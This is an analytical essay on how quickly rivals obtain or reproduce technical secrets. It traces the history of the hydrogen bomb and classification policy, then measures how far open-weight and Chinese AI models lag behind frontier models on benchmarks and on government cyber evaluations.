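The Soviets also probably lacked good samples. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the American test, hoping to find traces of it, but that a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down a drain. His story shows that Soviet scientists thought of the method, but not that they succeeded with it.

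Bethe found the timing persuasive because he thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to analyse the debris and then design and build a bomb. The designers took 22 months from their first recorded idea to the test, which leaves 14 months, enough time for the analysis. But if they had learned about compression from the debris early in 1953, it is hard to see why they kept working on the Classical Super until the end of the year. At most, the debris may have given them a hint that they understood only later.

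### What Soviet participants said

Lev Feoktistov, who worked on the Soviet two-stage bomb, remembered new ideas arriving "suddenly like light in a dark kingdom". Colleagues credited Zeldovich, Sakharov, both or somebody else, but never with certainty. Feoktistov does not name a source for the idea, so his account fits a group discovery but does not rule out a hint from outside. *Soviet scientists speak out* reports a lecture at the Kurchatov Institute in which Khariton and Yuri Smirnov rejected Western claims about the hydrogen bomb more firmly. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov later returned to the subject in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996).

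These men had an interest in claiming the work as their own, and most Soviet scientists never knew what the intelligence services had supplied, so documents written at the time are better evidence. The January 1954 memo shows what looks like a Sloika as the second stage, with a fission bomb to compress it. Wellerstein and Geist infer that the Soviets came to the idea while trying to improve the Sloika, whose conventional explosives could not compress the fuel enough. Even after they had their own two-stage design, Soviet scientists told the leadership that they were not sure American bombs worked on the same principle, which they would have known from a stolen description of the American design.

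Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two former American weapons scientists, claimed in their book *The Nuclear Express* (2009) that an unidentified spy at Los Alamos had given the Soviets the idea for the hydrogen bomb. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reports that historians found the case sketchy but worth investigating. *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), from the Russian weapons centre at Sarov, acknowledges that espionage helped the early Soviet work but holds that many important ideas were independent.

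The Soviets probably discovered the two-stage idea themselves. They had stolen some early American work and knew that the Americans had succeeded, but there is good evidence that they developed the rest from their own design.

### Britain, China and France

Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had worked out the idea from debris the United States gave them from the Soviet test of November 1955. This is the most direct testimony that anybody learned the secret from fallout, but it is second-hand. Designers at Aldermaston, the British weapons laboratory, seem already to have been discussing two-stage bombs in the autumn of 1955, so the debris may only have confirmed that they were on the right track. Britain tested its first two-stage bomb in May 1957, but the yield was well below a megaton. The test of 8 November reached 1.8 megatons.

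According to Chinese accounts, the country's physicists worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb without foreign help. A theoretical group began work on the bomb around the end of 1960, a few months after the last Soviet experts left. Yu Min, a physicist trained entirely in China, found a workable principle in late 1965 during several months of calculations in Shanghai. China tested the principle at reduced power in December 1966 and exploded a full-scale bomb of about 3 megatons in June 1967.

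Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that he could not explain how China had developed a hydrogen bomb so quickly. Part of the explanation is that the usual figure of two years and eight months starts from China's first fission test. Chinese theorists had begun work almost four years before that test, so the hydrogen bomb took about six and a half years, roughly as long as the Soviet Union took to get from its first fission bomb to its first two-stage one.

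No one has produced evidence that China stole the idea, and Soviet instructors are very unlikely to have taught it before they left if the Chinese group was still looking for it five years later. Chinese writers do have a patriotic reason to stress independence, however, and they cannot rule out that someone took a hint from fallout or from American papers about fallout.

France took longest. Pierre Billaud, a physicist who worked on the French bomb, later wrote that his colleague Michel Carayol thought of the right approach in April 1967. It was one of several ideas, and the laboratory did not take it up at once. That September, by his account, Sir William Cook, who had helped lead the British hydrogen bomb programme, told a French military attaché in London enough to show that Carayol was right. The laboratory then dropped the alternatives and tested a bomb eleven months later.

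Britain was trying to join the European Economic Community at the time, and the French assumed that the hint was meant to win over President de Gaulle. He vetoed the application in November. The story depends mainly on French recollections, so the motive and the exact words are uncertain. If Billaud was right about Carayol, the laboratory already had the idea, and the hint helped it recognize that the idea was correct. That probably saved months, and perhaps much longer if the laboratory would otherwise have kept ignoring Carayol.

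### What it was worth to know that the bomb worked

Knowing that a weapon is possible helps most when the search for it is going badly, because a country that has seen a rival's test knows its own failures do not mean the bomb is impossible. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the American calculations of 1950 "would have led nearly every scientist to give up".

Suppose, as an invented example, that a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a hydrogen bomb is possible. If it is possible, the government's scientists have a 30 per cent chance of finding the way each year. After three years without success, the chance that the bomb is possible at all has fallen to

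(0.4 × 0.7³) / (0.4 × 0.7³ + 0.6) ≈ 19 per cent

The chance of success in the fourth year is then only about 6 per cent, and the government may well stop paying. If a rival has already exploded a hydrogen bomb, the chance is still 30 per cent, however badly the first three years went.

Soviet scientists were in something like this position at the end of 1953. They gave up the Classical Super and wrote down the two-stage idea within weeks. They had good reason to keep looking, because Mike had exploded with the force of more than 10 million tons of TNT. But they had not needed that test to start work, since their enlarged programme was more than four years old by then, and the Sloika would have given them a powerful weapon in any case.

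Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore laboratory, still thought it very probable that the Soviet two-stage bomb would have come "very much later" without the American test. Sakharov wrote in 1989 that Stalin and Beria would have pursued the bomb whatever the United States did. Both may be correct, because the Soviets could have pursued it regardless and still taken much longer to build it without the test. Mike's success probably hastened the Soviet bomb, though no one can say by how much.

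Vannevar Bush had urged the State Department to postpone the test. He was sure that the Soviets would learn from it, and he wanted to seek an agreement that neither side would test hydrogen bombs. Not testing was the only way to hide that the bomb worked. In 1970 the Defense Science Board concluded that nobody had ever kept a discovery of that importance secret. Its panel, which included Teller, added that neither Britain nor China "was long delayed" in developing hydrogen weapons, despite American and Soviet secrecy.

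Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible could justify a search for a design, but it did not ensure that a government would carry one out. France and China both knew this from 1952, and France had a fission bomb more than four years before China, yet China developed a hydrogen bomb before France did. China had put a group of theorists to work early, while the French programme had a low priority until the mid-1960s and no highly enriched uranium of its own until 1967.

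Secrecy therefore delayed each rival by a different amount. If the United States had published the idea in March 1951, the Soviets would have had it two years and ten months sooner. They might not have been able to use it at once, since they had little experience with fission bombs and had yet to build the Sloika, so secrecy more likely delayed them by one to two and a half years. Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb in July 1954 and had the idea by about the end of 1955, so secrecy can hardly have delayed it by more than a year and a half. China had the idea about a year after its first fission test, and publication might have given it the bomb a year or two sooner. Secrecy could have delayed France by several years, but only if the French government would have used the idea once it had it.

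## From 1964: tests and estimates of how long secrets last

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore asked newcomers to design an atomic bomb for an imaginary country, to find out how far physicists could get with published material alone. The experience of the countries that followed the United States does not show this, because each had some help from an earlier programme.

### The Nth Country Experiment

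In the 1950s, American analysts wondered which country would be the fourth to have nuclear weapons. After France tested its bomb in 1960, they wrote about the "Nth country" instead. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could achieve without classified information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the surviving records, with heavy deletions.

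David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, started work in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything public, use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help. They held clearances, because the law made any weapon design they produced secret from the moment they created it, but they had to avoid classified material. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing. James Frank, the weapon designer who edited their report, said this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

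The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took three. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one about a year later, after roughly three man-years of work. In April 1967 they held a "hypothetical test". Dobson and Selden then briefed Los Alamos, the CIA and other agencies in the style of a television news programme. They didn't learn the result until after their last briefing at Livermore, when Frank told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

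Nobody built the bomb, so the result depends on the judgement of Livermore's own designers. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, the team knew that a bomb was possible and could draw on twenty years of published physics. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. The team also noticed what they called possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the open literature, but censors have deleted the details and the list of published works that the team had used.

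Three years may be an overestimate in one respect. The team chose a plutonium implosion bomb partly because it was a more interesting problem than a uranium gun, which they admitted they could have designed much sooner. Two reviewers said that a real government might care more about quick results.

The experiment did not cover producing the plutonium, which had taken real programmes longest. An appendix estimated that a plutonium plant would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Britain took almost seven years from approving its first plutonium reactor to its first test. A country that started work on its reactor and its bomb design at the same time would probably have had the design well before the plutonium, so keeping the design secret would have delayed it very little, if at all. The experimenters were less confident about the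 hydrogen bomb, and saw no way to produce a credible design for one without a test.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 a journalist provided a second, much less controlled test. Howard Morland, a former Air Force pilot with little scientific training, spent several months working out the principle of the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. He read encyclopaedias and other public sources, toured weapons factories and interviewed people who worked on nuclear weapons. When the magazine sent his article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, the government sued to stop publication.

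Hans Bethe told the court in a sworn statement that the ideas Morland described did not appear in the public literature. In March a federal judge forbade *The Progressive* to publish Morland's article. That spring, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, a researcher found reports on hydrogen bombs that officials had declassified by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, described much the same ideas. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in November.

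Morland's result is weaker evidence about independent discovery than Livermore's. He had talked to people who knew the answer and could watch how they reacted to his guesses, which Livermore had tried to prevent. He also described only a principle, and nobody could have built a bomb from his article. The government confirmed to foreign readers that he was broadly right by suing him.

The idea took 28 years to get from Los Alamos to a magazine. By then the Soviet Union had known it for 25 years, and the last of the other four governments to learn it had known it for twelve. The date a secret becomes public is therefore a poor guide to when rivals obtained it.

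### The Seitz report

In late 1969 the Defense Science Board set up a task force on secrecy, led by the physicist Frederick Seitz. It had nine members, including Edward Teller, and consulted Eugene Wigner, who had helped decide which fission papers to withhold in 1940. The Pentagon asked it, among other things, how long classified information could reasonably be expected to stay unknown to potential enemies.

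The task force wrote that "one may guess" that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average. For vital information, it advised against relying on secrecy for more than one year. The task force was more pessimistic in the summary of its report, where it said classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years and one year was a more reasonable assumption. Quist quotes only the summary in his handbook at FAS.

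The figures in both versions are guesses by experienced people and are not based on a calculation or a list of cases. They estimate the time until a secret is compromised by any means, including independent discovery, so they do not show when a rival could build anything.

The four atomic secrets and eight other wartime secrets dated in earlier sections allow a rough check. The median time before the first rival obtained each secret was about two years, and the average was roughly three. These are famous secrets, not a random sample, but they suggest that five years is rather high as an average. Three of the twelve lasted more than five years, but four lasted less than one, which supports the task force's warning about vital information.

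The task force saw little to gain from classifying basic research and thought most early development should be open too. It considered classification most useful near the "blueprint" stage, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, which companies also hide from competitors. Once the armed forces had deployed a weapon, it thought too many people would know about it for tight secrecy to be realistic. It made an exception for the weapon's vulnerabilities, which it wanted to keep secret at least until they were fixed, provided that secrecy did not stop people from recognizing the problem.

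A Navy patent lawyer had made a similar point about manufacturing methods in 1950. A wartime Navy paint let ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed, whereas before they had needed to dock about every six months. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), he said he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time. But he thought a patent application for it should be kept secret, because it "tells the complete story".

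The task force estimated that the government would benefit from classifying up to 90 per cent less scientific and technical information. It wanted every classified document to have an expiry date, usually between one and five years away, whereas much Top Secret technical information then took twelve years to become public. Some members would have preferred complete openness, but the group agreed that this was not practical. John Foster, a former Pentagon research director whom the task force had consulted while he held that post, told the Senate in 1974 that there could be "no magic formula" for the number of years. Quist also mentions an estimate that information on some conventional weapons becomes obsolete in about five years. If so, a secret may lose its value before anybody steals it.

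### Quist's equation

Quist tried to estimate the risk of espionage from the number of people who know a secret. In *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix to his handbook, he gives the equation

probability of deliberate disclosure = *k* × *N*

where *N* is the number of people who know the information and *k* is the chance that any one of them will give it to an adversary government. From the number of cleared Americans publicly known to have spied in recent decades, he puts *k* at about 1 in 100,000. He warns that this could be wrong by a factor of ten. It also leaves out spies whom nobody caught.

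For large groups the result is better read as an expected number of spies, because a probability cannot exceed one. An expected number of 1.25, for example, means about a 71 per cent chance of at least one spy, if people decide independently whether to spy. The Manhattan Project had about 125,000 workers at its peak, but only a few of them knew anything worth stealing, so the choice of *N* matters a great deal:

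| Group | People | Expected spies | Range with a tenfold error | Known spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project at its peak | 125,000 | 1.25 | 0.13 to 12.5 | At least 7 |
| Technical staff at Los Alamos | About 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.003 to 0.3 | 4 |
| People who knew how to make the bomb | About 150 | 0.0015 | 0.00015 to 0.015 | At least 1 |

The seven are Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Seborer, McNutt, Koval and Hiskey. The figure of 150 comes from Gordon Dean's 1950 remark about Fuchs, so it is only a rough guide to 1945.

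For the whole project, the equation is correct to within its stated error. But it is meant to apply to people who know the secret, and at Los Alamos, where a larger share of people did, it predicts less than a hundredth of the actual number of spies. Even with *k* ten times higher, the chance of four or more spies among 3,000 people would be below 1 in 3,000. The equation therefore fits the whole project largely by coincidence, because including tens of thousands of construction workers and machine operators who knew almost nothing offsets a value of *k* that is far too low for the scientists.

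This is probably because *k* depends on the rival. Quist notes that most spies caught in the years before he wrote had started spying only after gaining access to secrets. Several of the spies in the bomb project already sympathised with the Soviet Union when they joined. Few scientists there felt that way about Germany, so the same 3,000 people were much less likely to spy for it.

The constant also covers an unspecified period. It is the share of cleared people who turn out to be spies, not a yearly rate, so the equation gives the same answer for a week-old secret and a forty-year-old one. Estimating how long a secret will last therefore requires an added assumption about time. If the 1 in 100,000 were spread over ten years, for example, each person would have a 1 in a million chance of spying in any year. With 3,000 people, the average wait for the first spy would be more than 300 years.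 By comparison, Los Alamos had been open for about 20 months when Hall delivered his first report.

Quist's treatment of careless talk may be more useful. The number of possible conversations rises roughly with the square of the number of people:

| How 1,000 people are grouped | Possible pairs |
|---|---|
| One group of 1,000 | 499,500 |
| Ten separate groups of 100 | 49,500 |
| One hundred separate groups of 10 | 4,500 |

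He concludes that a large project may leak mainly through conversations between colleagues in insecure places, and that dividing the project into isolated groups reduces this risk. Dividing the project protects much less against a deliberate spy, who needs only one conversation with a courier.

### Why a rival may still fail to copy

A rival that obtains a secret may still be unable to use it. In a 1995 article, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the weapons could be partly "uninvented". If designers stopped working and trained no successors, documents alone would not preserve their skill, and a later generation would have to relearn much of it by trial and error. Part of that skill is judgement, which young designers acquire when senior colleagues criticise their proposals, and part is practical, such as working with explosives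 and electronics.

Frank held a similar view, although he had overseen the Nth Country Experiment. He told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about fission weapons, but that most technical people would find understanding much harder to pass on. His experiment is evidence against a strong version of this claim, because newcomers produced a plausible design without a teacher. But they did not have to build the weapon, and some of the most experienced designers in the world told them that their design would work. A country without such people would have had to trust its calculations or carry out a test.

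In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Gilli and Gilli extend the argument from nuclear weapons to modern weapons in general. They argue that military technology has become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. In an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, they quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". The 2019 paper's historical comparison is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made earlier ones obsolete. Imperial Germany built comparable ships and challenged British superiority, and its first entered service only about three years later. China, by contrast, was still struggling to make jet fighters that matched American ones, despite having far better means of stealing information.

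Jet engines show why the last part of the work takes so long. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli point out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. A nearly correct copy may therefore be useless, and a drawing cannot show which small differences in materials or assembly will cause a failure. China was still having trouble with the engines of both the J-15, an older type of fighter, and its newest aircraft.

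China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, more than eleven years after the American F-22, and later versions use Chinese engines. This gap is much longer than the Seitz report's five years, but it measures how long China took to reproduce the technology, and nobody can say how much of that time was due to secrecy. If Gilli and Gilli are right about complexity, theft helps a rival less than people fear. Publication would also help it less, so classifying the same information would delay the rival less than the long gap suggests.

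### What secrecy costs its owner

Classification can also slow technical progress in the country that uses it. The Seitz task force believed the American lead in microwave electronics and computers had grown after the government released its wartime research in 1946. It also doubted that transistors would have developed as well in secret. It could not test these beliefs, because nobody knows how the same fields would have developed under classification.

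*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) measures part of the cost of secrecy by studying American patent applications that the government made secret during the Second World War. A law of July 1940 let the patent office suspend applications for as long as necessary and forbid inventors to disclose their inventions. Examiners sent sensitive applications to a special office, where technical staff from four agencies reviewed them. A recommendation from one agency was enough for a secrecy order. Inventors could not appeal, and anyone who broke the rules risked two years in prison. The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one application in 25. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all those still in force.

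Important inventions were more likely to become secret, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. But because most of the orders ended on the same day, an invention from 1940 had usually stayed secret for years, and one from 1945 for only months. This let Gross compare each secret patent with open ones from the same year and technical field, then check whether the difference changed with the length of secrecy. He used later citations to measure how much other inventors had built on each patent.

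Longer secrecy reduced later work building on an invention, at least when the inventor had no contract with the main wartime research agency. Relative to open patents, these inventors' secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive any citations than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. The difference appeared mainly in inventions that followed three or four years after the original and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-up work, not a permanent loss. He found no such effect for the agency's contractors, perhaps because they could more easily get permission to share secret inventions and had the government as a customer.

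Companies also changed what they worked on. If the government had made all of a firm's wartime applications in a field secret, instead of hardly any, the firm was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field between 1946 and 1950. The effect was still 25 points in the late 1950s. For small firms, the drop was 67 points in the first five years after the war. Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched Du Pont's catalogues for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. Almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 they appeared about as often as the other terms.

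The study's data miss follow-up work from before 1947, when the patent office began printing citations. They would also miss inventions by any firms that kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the harm to American technology as a whole may have been small.

Gross also found that new technical words from secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in books until 1945, when their use jumped. He concludes that the secrecy orders kept inventions out of public view, but they did not necessarily keep them from foreign governments. The Soviet Union had obtained a complete proximity fuze by 1945, so the orders may have hindered American inventors more than Soviet ones.

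A government that keeps a result secret should subtract the delay to its own work from the delay to its rival's. Suppose secrecy keeps a result from a rival for two years, but the government's own next improvement arrives nine months late because fewer people could work on it. Its lead is then only 15 months longer than it would have been with publication. The loss may be greater if someone outside the project would have made the improvement, because the government may never learn what it missed.

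Secrecy can also outlast any good reason for it. The House Committee on Government Operations found that 3,435 patent secrecy orders were in force in mid-1951 and 6,149 at the end of 1958, after which the number stayed above 4,000 for twenty years. Inventors had filed only 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. One company made classified radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft. By June 1970 it had 27,000 pounds of scrap that it could destroy only in a special blast furnace, and the Air Force faced a bill of about $650,000 for the waste at its various sites. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the patent application stayed secret until February 1975.

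## 2023 to 2026: how soon rival laboratories match a frontier AI model

Outside testers score most frontier AI models on the same tests soon after release, so they can measure the length of a lead more precisely than historians can for nuclear weapons. The usual measure is the lag, the time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival's model that does equally well. The lag is a time to reproduction, but it is counted from the leading model's release, which may be long after the leader first had the model working.

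Calculating a lag takes three steps:

1. Take the follower's model and its score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks.
2. Find the date on which a leading model first reached that score.
3. Count the days from that date to the follower's release.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several difficult benchmarks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. But by June the best closed model had reached 60, so Z.ai had only matched the leaders' March level.

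### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch used the index to measure how far open-weight models lagged. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. They counted the days since that date as the lag, then averaged the daily lags.

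ECI scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson redrew the benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an older frontier model if it beat that model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch study covering January 2023 to October 2025. The 2026 lag was six months under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model's central estimate to exceed the older model's.

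The May 2025 version of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, shows how much the rule matters. It scores 142.2 on Epoch's scale. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6, and the full o1 scored 142.8. All three lags below are defensible:

| Where the count starts | Date | Lag on 28 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of o1-mini, the last frontier model that R1 outscored | 12 September 2024 | 258 days |
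| Release of o1, the first model to outscore R1 | 17 December 2024 | 162 days |
| Release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, if R1 counts as level with o1 but not with Gemini | 31 March 2025 | 58 days |

The last row is closest to Epoch's main rule and counts doubtful cases in the follower's favor. The time it took to reproduce a particular model should be counted from that model's release.

Four months also seems low given Epoch's own figures. Edwards and Emberson found an average gap of 8 ECI points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months, which is closer to the stricter rule's result.

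### Chinese and American models

Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. This lag is longer than the one for open-weight models partly because some of the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024 were American, notably Meta's Llama series.

Leads among the top laboratories are shorter. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and that the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. For most of this period, an American laboratory's nearest rival was another American laboratory.

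### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro after its release in April 2026. Before seeing the results, CAISI chose nine benchmarks covering cyber attacks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public, so developers could not easily have trained their models on the questions.

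CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then converted the abilities into points on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 had 800 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260. These scores imply that on a task DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

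On this scale, DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own published scores had shown V4 matching models only two months old. CAISI's figure is more reliable because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report.

In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in cyber work to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

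Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two Chinese models on cyber tasks that month and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One set of tests had 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months before it.

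The other tests were simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. The main one had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier for cyber work. AISI gave less weight to these results because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

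AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warned that these tests support no conclusions about other abilities. It also said the result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

Three months later, the next major Chinese model had not matched that jump. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the two institutes tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, the best models gained full control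 of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The institutes did not give a lag in months. For gaining full control of a program, no lag could be calculated because Moonshot had not yet matched any of the leaders.

| Source | Comparison | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and frontier models, January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and frontier models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
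| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |

Most of these results fall between four and eight months, the same range that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites from outside data. It is less clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking, because Epoch's average rose slightly in 2026 while AISI's lag for cyber work fell. Both changes are small compared with the effect of choosing a different rule or set of tests.

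### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later.

OpenAI published o1-preview's scores and a general account of its training. The company had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It reported that results improved with more training and with more time to reason before answering. It withheld the weights, the training data, the model's size and the details of the method. Users saw only summaries of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full reasoning.

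DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that allowed commercial use, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. Its team started with V3, a general model it had released on 26 December, and used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems that a computer could check. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. It also learned to write longer chains of reasoning without being shown how, but they were hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, the team first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning and added further rounds of training for other kinds of task.

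DeepSeek later said the reasoning training cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $5.6 million for V3's final training run. Neither figure includes staff, failed experiments or the purchase of chips. Distillation may also have helped, as OpenAI alleged, although DeepSeek could not copy o1's reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden.

On DeepSeek's own figures, R1 looked level with OpenAI's best model, scoring 79.8 per cent on the mathematics competition against 79.2 for the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December. But according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, results on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, showed that R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but had not caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claiming that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is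 surely an exaggeration, but they are right that a model can match another's test scores and still be less useful.

The details that OpenAI withheld probably delayed DeepSeek very little. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview, and claimed similar results in mathematics. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's release, it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. Alibaba previewed a reasoning model in late November and Google did in December, and Moonshot announced one on the same day as R1.

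OpenAI's announcement had shown all of them which approach worked, and the general description was enough for laboratories that already had strong models and experience with reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had published its full method in September, DeepSeek would still have needed some weeks to apply it, so withholding the details might have delayed the November preview by one or two months. It may not have delayed R1 itself at all, because R1 was built on V3, which DeepSeek finished only in December.

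OpenAI's silence before it released o1-preview may have extended its lead more than its secrecy afterward. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had made a breakthrough on a project called Q*, which could solve some school mathematics problems, and it later linked this project to the work that became o1. If the reports were right, OpenAI had at least the beginnings of the method about ten months before o1-preview. DeepSeek released R1 around 14 months after that first report, more than three times the 130 days between o1-preview and R1.

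### When the clock starts

Lags are usually counted from a model's release, which leaves out the time it spent inside the laboratory that made it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Meta's largest Llama 3 model matched GPT-4 more than a year after that release, and counting from the end of GPT-4's training adds seven months to the lag.

But the follower's model also exists before its release. If both laboratories wait equally long between training and release, the published lag is correct. If the leader waits seven months, the follower waits two, and their releases are six months apart, the follower finished training 11 months after the leader. A laboratory that is behind has good reason to release quickly, so the published lag is probably too short more often than too long.

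Edwards and Emberson point out that leading laboratories do not always release their best models, for safety or commercial reasons. Their index can also score a model only if it has enough public test results. The lag cannot be measured from an unreleased model, so if the leaders become more secretive, the measured lag may shrink while the real one grows.

### Public tests and private ones

Developers can train a model to do well on a public benchmark, either deliberately or by collecting data that resembles it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls this standard practice at a remarkable number of laboratories, many of which buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail. Z.ai may have a slightly stronger motive than most because its benchmark results affect its share price.

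In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 came much closer to GPT-5.5 on a public test than on an unpublished one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42 and 78 per cent. Training on the public test may explain part of the difference. PortBench may also separate strong models better, since scores on an easier test bunch together near the top.

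Private tests as a group also show a wider gap between open and closed models than public benchmarks, which understate it by almost a factor of two, according to *how far behind are open models*. Doubling Epoch's four months would give eight, the same as CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4. Private tests may also overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies to keep their questions private, and a poor set-up can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running the Chinese models on its own rented servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' results.

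How close a model appears to the frontier can depend as much on its developer's choice of benchmarks as on its training. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, according to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* But a week after its release, the British and American institutes found that it was much worse at cyber attacks than the most recent leading models.

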